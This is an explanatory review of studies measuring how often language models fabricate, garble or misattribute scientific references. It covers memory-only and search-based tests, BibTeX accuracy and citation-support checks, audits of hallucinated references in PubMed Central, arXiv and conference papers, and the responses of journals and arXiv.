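In the largest test of medical references from memory, Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest fabrication rate, at 98.4%. The five models first released in 2026 had a rate of 35.3%, compared with 55.4% for all 26.

This study gave every model the same task, so it provides better evidence of progress than a comparison of separate papers. GPT-4o gave a real paper with a working identifier in 47.1% of its responses, and GPT-5.5 did so in 75.8%. Newer models may also recall details better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified real papers about equally often, at 76.6% and 77.6%, but Sonnet listed the authors correctly for only 28.7% of them, compared with 78.7% for Opus. However, Opus is a more powerful product line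 than Sonnet, so the release date may not be the main reason for the difference.

Across all 26 models, the most common mistake in citing a real paper was to name the first author correctly and invent the co-authors. For every developer with models of several sizes in the test, the smallest model gave the fewest real papers with working identifiers. An average for "2026 models" therefore depends heavily on which sizes the researchers included.

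Topaz and colleagues took 50 of their 69 passages from published articles in which the missing reference had been fabricated. The models rarely reproduced the published fabrication, and when they made up a reference, it was usually a new one.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked models released in the second half of the year for medical references from memory, probably partly because of publication delays. *Open-source versus proprietary large language models for academic writing in medicine*, published in September 2026, found that most references from DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-o1 were inaccurate or hallucinated, but both models date from around the start of 2025. Current models may well do better, given the improvement within Topaz and colleagues' study, but we don't know by how much.

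### What small studies can establish

A small study in one specialty can show that a failure happens in realistic use. A neurologist who reads Seifi and Seyfi's paper has good reason not to trust a list of references from these chatbots with search off. Specialists can also catch errors that an automated check would miss. A large difference between models on the same prompts, such as the one between DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, probably reflects a real difference in how they perform on that task.

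Small differences are much less informative. If three references in a list of ten are fabricated, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and even that assumes the references are independent. Collecting more references from the same few prompts adds less precision than collecting independent ones. Topaz and colleagues had 24,518 responses from only 69 passages, so their overall fabrication rate of 55.4% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. If every response had been independent, the margin would have been about 0.6 points.

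Someone might still be tempted to put the published rates in order of date and draw a line through them. The line would start at 69% in February 2023, fall to 18% for GPT-4 that April, stay near 20% for GPT-4o in 2025, drop to 7% for ChatGPT-5 in early 2026 and then jump to 28% in neurocritical care in March. Most of that movement probably comes from the tests and not from the models. GPT-4o's results in three of the studies show how much the test can matter:

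| Study | Request to GPT-4o | References that the researchers could confirm as real |
|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | Six mental health reviews | 80% |
| Topaz and colleagues | One missing reference in a biomedical passage | 47%, counting only those with a working identifier |
| Zhao and colleagues | Five references for a question in one of six fields | 24% |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same, within a range of recent years | 2% |

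Linardon and colleagues searched by hand and accepted real works with wrong details, while the other two teams had stricter rules. The version of GPT-4o that Linardon's team used may also have had access to search. Whether the results appear to rise or fall over time depends only on the order in which the studies came out. To measure progress, researchers would need to run the same prompts several times on each new model, with the same search settings and checking rules.

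## Experiments with models that search: does the paper exist, and does it back the claim?

Retrieval prevents most fabricated references, because the model can copy a real record instead of recalling one. The model can still miscopy the record, cite the record of a different paper, or cite a real paper for a claim that the paper does not make.

### From a search result to a reference

OpenScholar, a research system for answering scientific questions, draws its references from text it retrieves. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) split the text of 45 million open-access papers into 250-word passages and turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question and fetches the 100 closest passages. It adds results from an academic search engine and a web search, and a second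 model scores each passage for relevance. The language model then writes an answer from the best passages and cites the passage each claim relies on.

In this design, the model does not have to write out an author list or a DOI. Its citation marker points to a passage that the software fetched from a real paper, so the model has very little opportunity to invent a paper.

Many chatbots read the search results and then write the reference themselves. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, warns that the model may corrupt the data at this step, even if it is connected to a database.

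Szeider tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, in an experiment that Rao and Callison-Burch summarise. With web search alone, 28.2% of the references were perfect. When software copied the database record directly into the output, 82.7% were perfect. In a third version, the model read the database record and wrote the reference itself. It no longer corrupted any details, but it left out the DOI, volume and pages 36.5% of the time.

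### Nine chatbots on general surgery

In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) tested whether chatbots give real sources to patients. On 20 August 2025 they asked nine chatbots six questions, such as "What are the risks of gallbladder removal?" They asked each question once on its own and once with "Please provide references" at the end. The answers contained 1,249 references, including web pages and journal articles. Three clinicians rated the quality of the sources from 1 to 5.

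| Chatbot | References per answer, not requested | References per answer, requested | Hallucinated, when requested | Quality, when requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0 | 12.3 | 1.9% | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-5 Think | 10.7 | 14.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4.2 | 10% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek DeepThink | 0 | 4.7 | 25% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3 | 11.0 | 0% | 3.7 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 4.8 | 34% | 4.3 |
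| Grok 4 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 0% | 3.7 |
| Perplexity Search | 9.3 | 17.7 | 0% | 3.9 |
| Perplexity Research | 31.0 | 46.0 | 0% | 4.3 |

Search probably explains much of this pattern, but Sidhu and colleagues do not list which chatbots had it turned on, and they mention retrieval only for ChatGPT-5 Think. Both Perplexity products are search engines, and Gemini's citations linked to the relevant part of a web page, so these three almost certainly searched too. It is less clear whether Grok 4 did, although it gave about 15 references per answer whether or not the question asked for them.

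The other four chatbots gave no references until the researchers asked for them, and only these four hallucinated any. We would expect this if they had answered from memory and then produced references on demand. The two DeepSeek versions gave plain lists of references at the end of their answers, often without working links.

The study cannot separate the effect of search from other differences between the chatbots. Grok 4 is newer than Grok 3, for example, and might have done better even without search. The numbers are also small. Grok 3 gave about 29 references, so its 34% hallucination rate amounts to about ten references. Sidhu and colleagues counted both irrelevant and nonexistent references as hallucinated, so some of those ten may be real pages.

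A model can cite real sources that are of poor quality. ChatGPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 1.9%, but its sources had the lowest quality score, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. The study did not test whether a source backs the sentence that cites it.

The zero rates fit results from other medical tests. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, the reviewers verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, the only errors in the short lists of cardiology papers were minor ones in titles, DOIs or author names.

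### Finding the paper but garbling the record

Small errors in a reference matter more when a program uses it. Many scientists keep references as BibTeX entries, which are machine-readable records with a separate field for each detail. AI agents that help write papers now also produce these entries. Rao and Callison-Burch tested how accurately models with search can write them.

The researchers chose 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. About two-fifths were highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, and a slightly smaller group had few or no citations. The rest came from 2025 and 2026, mostly after the models' training data ended. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title of each paper with one or two authors' names, and asked for the BibTeX entry. This task was much easier than finding papers on a topic, because the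 prompt already identified the paper.

The researchers checked each entry against publisher and database records, and accepted the details of either a preprint or a published version. Of about 23,000 fields, 83.6% were correct, but only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field. The table gives the share of fields that were wrong or missing.

| Field | All papers | Highly cited | Rarely cited | Recent |
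|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of publication | 8.9% | 0.6% | 8.0% | 27.6% |
| First author's surname | 8.9% | 2.7% | 9.6% | 20.2% |
| Year | 11.7% | 1.3% | 11.7% | 33.0% |
| Journal or conference | 12.4% | 2.6% | 12.0% | 33.0% |
| Volume | 16.7% | 10.2% | 17.5% | 42.8% |
| Title | 19.4% | 9.4% | 25.6% | 28.4% |
| Pages | 22.5% | 6.8% | 25.1% | 58.6% |
| DOI | 24.5% | 10.0% | 27.0% | 47.8% |
| Issue number | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.5% | 40.7% |

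Most of these errors are omissions rather than fabrications. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% came from a different paper or the wrong version. Titles had a high error rate even though the prompt supplied them, mainly because of small differences in wording or formatting.

In one entry, Gemini correctly identified a well-known 2012 paper on social networks but gave its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. GPT-5 made a more serious error when citing a 2016 conference abstract about cancer recurrence after surgery to remove a kidney and ureter. It gave the title, journal and DOI of another 2016 paper by the same first author on the same disease.

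Errors like GPT-5's were rare. Of the 1,372 entries with errors, 65% had only one or two wrong fields, and just 14 had three or more fields from another source. When the journal was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore suggest checking the author, journal and year first, since together they reveal most cases where the model has the wrong paper.

### Why search did not fix the recent papers

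Although the models searched for 97.4% of the entries, they got only 65.0% of fields right for recent papers, compared with 92.7% for highly cited ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still rely heavily on memory and often find the right paper but reconstruct its details instead of copying them.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not show it directly. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell, using the companies' search tools, whether the model copied a detail from a page or produced it from memory. Recent papers may also be harder to find. GPT-5's training data ended in October 2024, so it could not have memorized AI papers from 2025 or 2026, yet it got 59.7% of fields right for the 2025 papers and only 34.6% for the 2026 papers. Slow indexing by search engines can explain that drop, but memory cannot.

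Searching more did not help either. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry, compared with ten for Claude and eight for Gemini. But Gemini got 83.4% of fields right on recent papers, while GPT-5 got 56.9% and Claude 54.7%.

### Correcting the entry from a database

Rao and Callison-Burch then gave the models access to clibib, a program that fetches a paper's official record from publishers' and library databases. They tried it in two ways.

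In the one-stage version, GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while searching and writing. This raised the share of correct fields from 80.9% to 85.3%. It fixed 43% of the errors but introduced new ones in 4.8% of the fields that had been correct.

In the two-stage version, the model first wrote its entry with web search alone. Software then looked up the paper in the database and checked that the titles roughly matched. If they did, the model received both entries and was told to replace its own details with the database's. Accuracy across all three models rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of correct fields became wrong.

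The researchers attribute the better result to separating the search from the revision. Another reason may be that the two-stage lookup appears to have started from the web address or DOI in the researchers' own file on each paper, while the one-stage models had to find an identifier themselves. A scientist who knows only a title would not have that advantage, so the gain in ordinary use could be smaller.

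Another possible objection is that clibib uses the same lookup service the researchers used to build their answer key. They repeated the analysis in the three fields where they had also consulted an independent database, and the gain was slightly larger there, so the improvement is unlikely to come just from the shared source.

### Real identifiers that open the wrong article

Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (September 2026) reported that advanced models often cite the wrong medical papers. It was based on a medRxiv preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's.

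Only 0.6% of these problems were fabricated references, or at most about 15 in the whole set. That share is far below the 21.3% that Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated from memory in Topaz and colleagues' study, though the tasks were different. Another 77% of the problems were what the researchers call misattributions, in which a valid PubMed identifier belongs to a different article.

The 77% figure counts references whose identifier and description do not match, though a reader may still be able to find the right paper from its title. PubMed identifiers were also the weakest field in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*. The figure does not measure the problem Yesil Science describes, "real papers cited for claims they never actually made". Someone would have to read the cardiology papers to learn whether they support the claims.

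Yesil Science reports no significant difference in error rate between popular and niche topics (p = 0.052) and concludes that both are equally prone to errors. A p-value so close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 is weak evidence that the rates are equal, and Rao and Callison-Burch found a clear difference between well-known and obscure papers.

Mismatched identifiers are fairly easy to catch automatically. Shin and colleagues had a language model check 270 references that experts had already judged, and it caught 60 of the 62 with problems. It wrongly flagged about three of the 208 good ones, based on its reported specificity of 98.6%.

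### How SourceCheckup tests support

None of these checks would reveal that a cited source does not back the claim. Most citation displays would not reveal it either. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that they show at most that a source exists. The article also discusses whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose, which depends on things like its study design and how current it is.

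*Prompt matters* tested chatbots on a disease of the penis. Two reviewers checked whether the cited sources existed and supported the claims. One of their categories is a link to a source that isn't the one named but does contain the information.

The best-known large test of support in medicine is SourceCheckup, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. An earlier account by four of the researchers, Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), describes the procedure:

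1. A language model writes medical questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference site UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
2. The model under test answers each question and gives its sources.
3. The software splits the answer into individual statements, so that each can pass or fail separately.
4. It fetches the sources and records which web addresses open a valid page.
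5. GPT-4 compares each statement with the sources and judges whether they support it.

A statement passes if at least one source in the answer supports it. An answer is fully supported only if every statement passes.

The method depends on GPT-4 being a good judge, so the researchers had doctors assess hundreds of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This suggests that the automated labels are about as reliable as one doctor's, though some may still be wrong. Judging whether a source supports a claim is also harder than checking whether the source exists, since even doctors who read the same source can disagree.

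In the 2024 version, the researchers tested five models on 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of them gave many web addresses that did not work. GPT-4 with web search did not have this problem, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in its sources, and nearly half of its answers had at least one unsupported statement. As few as 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported.

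These two figures for GPT-4 with search suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If every statement had a 70% chance of support, independently of the others, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The actual share was just over half. Some questions therefore seem much harder to answer with sources than others. Questions from Reddit had the lowest share of fully supported answers, at 30%, perhaps because people's own questions often mix several problems and no single page answers them.

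Under this scoring, a statement passes even if the source that supports it is attached to a different sentence, so the share of individual citations that fail could be higher than 30%. Dassen and colleagues counted individual citations and found that about 19% failed, but they used different questions and supplied the documents to the model.

The models in the 2024 test are now old, and current ones may well do better. But search products had the same problem outside medicine. *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* describes a test in which Pranav Narayanan Venkit of Salesforce and colleagues put 303 queries to popular tools. Between a quarter and a half of the claims in ordinary search modes were unsupported, as were 97.5% of those from one "deep research" product, which writes long reports after many searches.

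### One claim through both checks

In one answer in the SourceCheckup test, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator and cited a source. Defibrillators treat cardiac arrest with an electric shock. The current flows one way in a monophasic machine and both ways in a biphasic one.

A reader checks that a source exists by opening the link and comparing the page with the reference. The source is real and about defibrillators, so the reference passes. It would also pass an automated search for the title and the checks used in most of the medical studies that measure hallucination rates.

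To check whether a source supports a claim, the reader has to state exactly what the source needs to show. Here it must give a starting dose of 360 joules for monophasic machines. Stanford HAI reports that the source mentions only biphasic machines, so it cannot support a dose for monophasic ones.

The dose may still be correct for monophasic machines, and another source might confirm it. But a doctor who follows the link cannot verify it there, and someone who overlooks the difference between the machines could think that the page confirms it. The mistake could matter because hospitals have been moving to biphasic machines, which use lower currents.

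Another of GPT-4's answers included the claim that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, but according to the source, the evidence did not support this assumption. A check based on shared words could easily miss this contradiction, since the claim and the source are about the same criteria and use similar language.

### OpenScholar with and without retrieval

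Asai and colleagues compared models that search with models that do not, on questions that need evidence from several papers. Their benchmark has 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Researchers with relevant publications wrote long answers to 208 of them, taking about an hour on each.

Without retrieval, GPT-4o hallucinated 78% to 90% of its citations. OpenScholar's citation accuracy was similar to the experts'. The later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in February 2026, also examines whether the cited papers support the claims. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* quotes its finding that 78% to 98% of the titles from other models were fabricated, with the worst rates in biomedicine. Even when those models cited real papers, the abstracts mostly did not back the claims, so their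 citation accuracy was close to zero.

Part of OpenScholar's advantage comes from checking its own draft. After the first answer, the model writes up to three comments on what to improve, searches again if something is missing, and revises the text. It then looks for scientific claims without adequate support and adds citations from the passages it has retrieved. This last step could introduce errors, because the model is looking for a source to fit a sentence it has already written.

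Experts preferred the answers from OpenScholar's own small model to human-written ones 51% of the time. With GPT-4o as the writer, they preferred OpenScholar's answers 70% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4o alone. The GPT-4o comparison is a fairly direct test of the system around the model, since the same model wrote both sets of answers. However, the experts judged whole answers, and they may have preferred a fuller answer for reasons unrelated to its citations.

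The gap in support may also be somewhat exaggerated. A paper can back a claim in its results section without mentioning it in the abstract, so checking citations against abstracts will reject some good ones. OpenScholar can cite a passage from anywhere in an open-access paper, which makes support easier to show. But this could explain little of the gap, because at most 22% of the titles cited by the other models belonged to real papers.

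## Audits of invented references in published papers

A fabricated reference can end up in a published paper when an author copies it from a chatbot and nobody looks it up. Two large audits from May 2026 measured how often this happens. Both found a steep rise since 2024 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, but one audit's rate was about twenty times the other's.

### Counting titles that match nothing

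In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. (Zhao, Tang and Qian, who tested date limits in prompts, are a different team.) Three of the four collections hold preprints, papers posted online before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth was a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central.

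The procedure has four steps:

1. Software extracts the title from each reference.
2. It looks for that title in an index built from two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This step matches 95.1% of references.
3. A language model removes entries that are probably not academic works and repairs badly extracted titles. After a second search, 1.54% of references remain unmatched.
4. The software looks up the rest on Google Scholar. It accepts a title that has a clear record there or that several papers cite.

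Some of the unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, and such references existed before language models. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the unmatched rate from before language models as a baseline and count only the excess as hallucinated. If 1.00% of a collection's references had no match in 2022 and 1.39% had none in August 2025, the estimated hallucination rate would be 0.39%, or 390 in every 100,000 references. The method cannot identify which 390 of the 1,390 unmatched references are hallucinated.

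| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. The rates are far below those in experiments that ask models for references. We would expect this, because most references in a paper do not come from a model and authors check some of those that do.

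Subtracting a baseline removes errors that stay constant, but not errors that grow. Databases have had years to add a new paper cited in 2020, but only months to add one cited in August 2025, so the unmatched rate could rise even without language models. On the other hand, the method misses every false reference that has a real title, and Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound.

They also found that arXiv papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing have more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44 across subfields. Language models are therefore a likely cause of much of the rise, although fields that took up AI early may also cite more recent work.

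### How the references are spread, and what gets past reviewers

Most affected papers have only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem does not come from "a few bad apples".

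That conclusion is weaker for SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2.0 points. If those papers have reference lists of average length, their unmatched references make up at least 1.0% of all SSRN references, which is more than half of the 1.91% rate.

Last authors on papers with hallucinated citations had 27% to 73% fewer earlier publications than last authors on similar papers, depending on the collection. Single authors and small teams had higher rates of hallucinated citations than large teams. Real researchers named in hallucinated citations tend to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real citations. This is consistent with a model filling the author field with names that are common in its training data.

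arXiv's moderation stops some invented references. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in submissions that moderators rejected were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted submissions. But moderators do not systematically check reference lists, and an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent citations passed moderation.

Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. This figure covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't measure how many preprints journals rejected. It may also be too high if some of the unmatched references were real works, since journals had no reason to remove those.

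### Checking references one by one

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues (2026) published the other audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a letter to *The Lancet*. They covered 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, and did label individual references.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. For each reference with an identifier, software fetched the matching record and compared it with the reference. Filters then removed harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles. The software searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if it was in none of them, and as an error if it was in any of them but had the wrong identifier.

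An audit of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, 1 paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. This rose to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers, which is worrying because doctors often rely on reviews to summarize the evidence.

The system had a precision of 91%, so around 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may not be fabricated. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, said that the letter lacks considerable detail about its methods. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the researchers also did not estimate recall, so nobody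 knows how many fabricated references the system missed.

### Why the two rates differ twentyfold

In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of the references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues put the rate for PubMed Central in August at 0.27% and estimate that there were 8,140 hallucinated references that month, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years.

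| | Excess of unmatched titles | One-by-one checks |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central papers | 374,807, a 10% sample | 2.47 million |
| References searched | 19.2 million | 97.1 million of 125.6 million |
| What counts | No match for the title, above the earlier level | Identifier leads to a different record, and no database has the work |
| Result | An estimated total | A list of references |
| Rate in late 2025 | 0.27% | 0.013% |

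The most likely reason is that Topaz's team left out 28.5 million references, 23% of the total. Practical Neurology reports that these had no PubMed identifier, while *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the requirement as a DOI or a PubMed identifier. Either way, a paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only with one that belongs to something else. The model may have written that identifier, or a publisher's matching software may have attached it by mistake, a possibility raised in a reader's comment on Retraction Watch's article. In Seifi and Seyfi's test of chatbots, more than half of the fabricated references had neither a DOI nor a PubMed identifier.

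The papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 51 references each, so at a rate of 0.27%, 10,000 papers would contain about 1,370 fabricated references. Topaz's team found 51. The other 1,320 could all be among the roughly 115,000 references that the team skipped in those papers, if 1.1% of them were fabricated. That rate is believable, but no one seems to have checked the skipped references.

The filters may also have removed some fabricated references along with the harmless mismatches. Zhao and colleagues' figure may be too high, because a small rise in ordinary mismatches would greatly inflate an excess of 0.27%. The difference in dates can't explain the gap, since the rate was rising and comparing both audits in August would probably widen it.

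A third estimate falls in between. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe an analysis by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The software ranked just over 4,000 publications from 2025, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, compared with 0.2% of 2025 papers in the *Lancet* audit. Checking more than 100 would probably have turned up others. At 1.6%, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million publications from 2025 would be affected.

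The *Nature* sample covered every subject and included books, so it is only loosely comparable to the *Lancet* audit. The comparison suggests that the *Lancet* audit missed many fabricated references, but it does not confirm the higher rate. If affected publications averaged 1.4 fabricated references, as in the *Lancet* audit, and had about 50 references in total, the *Nature* result would mean that roughly 0.05% of references were fabricated.

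Automated matching can miss invented references and can also flag real ones. In January 2026, Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew that result in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The software that read references from PDF files had often joined a DOI to the text after it, so the DOI did not resolve. Of the 939 citations classed as phantoms, at least 652 were real works, 208 matched no entry in the papers' bibliographies and were probably fragments of tables and captions, and none was found to be fabricated.

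İlter then read the bibliographies from the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The automated search had classed eight of the 13 as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers. İlter points out that two of the 13 carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so looking up the number would seem to confirm them. Title searches and identifier checks can each miss fabricated references. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, so the rate from this sample of 50 papers is very uncertain.

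Zhao and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to PDF extraction errors because they had source files for 61% of arXiv papers and their baseline removes errors that occur at a steady rate.

### Conference papers checked by hand

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. Their software flagged references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences but had no close title match in the databases it searched. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers then looked up those references themselves.

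They counted a reference as hallucinated if they found no such paper, or if the closest paper differed in at least two key details, such as the title and authors. Only 295 of the 2,950 papers had a hallucinated reference, so reporting the software's output without checking it would have overstated the number of affected papers tenfold. About 5% of papers with a single candidate had a hallucinated reference, compared with all ten papers with nine or more candidates.

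The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.3%) to 275 in 2025 (2.6%). At EMNLP, the last conference of 2025, the share reached 3.7%. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers skipped references to most other venues and trusted the authors in doubtful cases. Matching errors are unlikely to explain the increase, since people checked every candidate paper in both years by the same rule.

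Other computer science audits show that peer review often fails to catch these references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found fewer cases in computing education, but the number in the proceedings of that field's main conference also rose, from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One reference in that audit has a real title and venue but entirely false authors, so Zhao and colleagues' title search would have accepted it.

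### What an audit cannot tell about the cause

An audit can establish that a reference matches no known work, but not how it got into the paper or which model, if any, wrote it. An author may have copied it from an earlier paper or a database. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai and colleagues found that another paper had already cited a non-existent work listed on Google Scholar, and that one wrong arXiv number had spread to hundreds of citations.

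Some of the references may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts. CIDRAP describes 11 papers from 2025 in one surgical journal with the same two core authors. The papers contain 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene-editing tests and gut bacteria. This pattern is suspicious, but the reference lists can't show whether a mill or two careless authors wrote the papers.

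The timing is also hard to interpret. Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team point to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, but that explains only part of the delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest the cause may be newer tools that search the web and assemble references automatically. This is a little surprising, since search prevents most fabricated references in experiments, but heavier use could still raise the total while the rate per reference falls. Alternatively, researchers may have been slow to start using chatbots for references.

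Authors sometimes explain how an invented reference got into their paper. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, got an alert that a dental journal article had cited a paper of his that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature* and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental article's co-authors told Naddaf and Quill that the reference came from a ChatGPT suggestion and had slipped in during drafting.

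### What arXiv and publishers now do

arXiv announced in May 2026 that it would suspend authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. Hallucinated references are one example. Another is a leftover remark from the chatbot, such as an offer to revise its summary. The librarian Aaron Tay points out that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, set out the policy in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page.

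arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave more detail to CERN Courier (2026). A detection algorithm picks out suspect papers, and readers can report others. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone added them without their consent. After the year, authors can ask to return, but in some cases arXiv will accept only work that has passed peer review, typically until they have submitted three such papers. Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale.

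Much of the difficulty comes from the number of submissions. arXiv received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Gault, 2026). From October 2026, each author may submit only two papers a month. Nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day, according to a *Nature* report relayed by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026). arXiv is testing language models for moderation, but Dietterich said it was still far from using them.

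Publishers and conferences differ in how strict they are. These are some of the policies they described to Naddaf and Quill and Retraction Watch:

- Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references.
- Taylor & Francis returns them to the authors, and usually rejects them if the false references are more than a small proportion.
- Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor problems.
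- IOP Publishing screens submissions to all of its own journals with Grounded AI's software.
- PLOS was still exploring screening in May 2026.
- ICLR, an AI conference, had software check more than 700,000 citations in its 2026 submissions. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, and the organisers rejected those in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference.

Individual editors can be stricter. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal for Taylor & Francis, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references and does not let those authors resubmit the work.

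Grounded AI's chief executive says that its software flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published work. According to the *Nature* article, this suggests that publishers catch many of them. This is compatible with the 85.3% survival rate from preprint to journal, because journals may reject many of the worst manuscripts and still leave false references in the papers they accept.

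Editors can't yet rely on software alone to judge references. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker flagged 32 of the 33, but also 36 of the 71 good references. At that rate, an editor would have to look up about 20 references in a paper with 40 good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the problems. The test used only three documents, and the tools had particular trouble extracting references from PDFs, so they may do better on other files.

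### Retraction, correction or nothing

In March 2026, Retraction Watch reported on a Springer Nature article about managing bowel surgery. A librarian had found that 12 of its 14 references did not exist. The article has since been retracted, according to Tay.

In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and editors disagree about what to do with such papers. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argue for retracting any paper that contains a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and prefers a correction for one or two incidental ones. Resnik takes a similar view. The dental journal corrected its reference to Cabanac's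 preprint in March, two months after he reported it.

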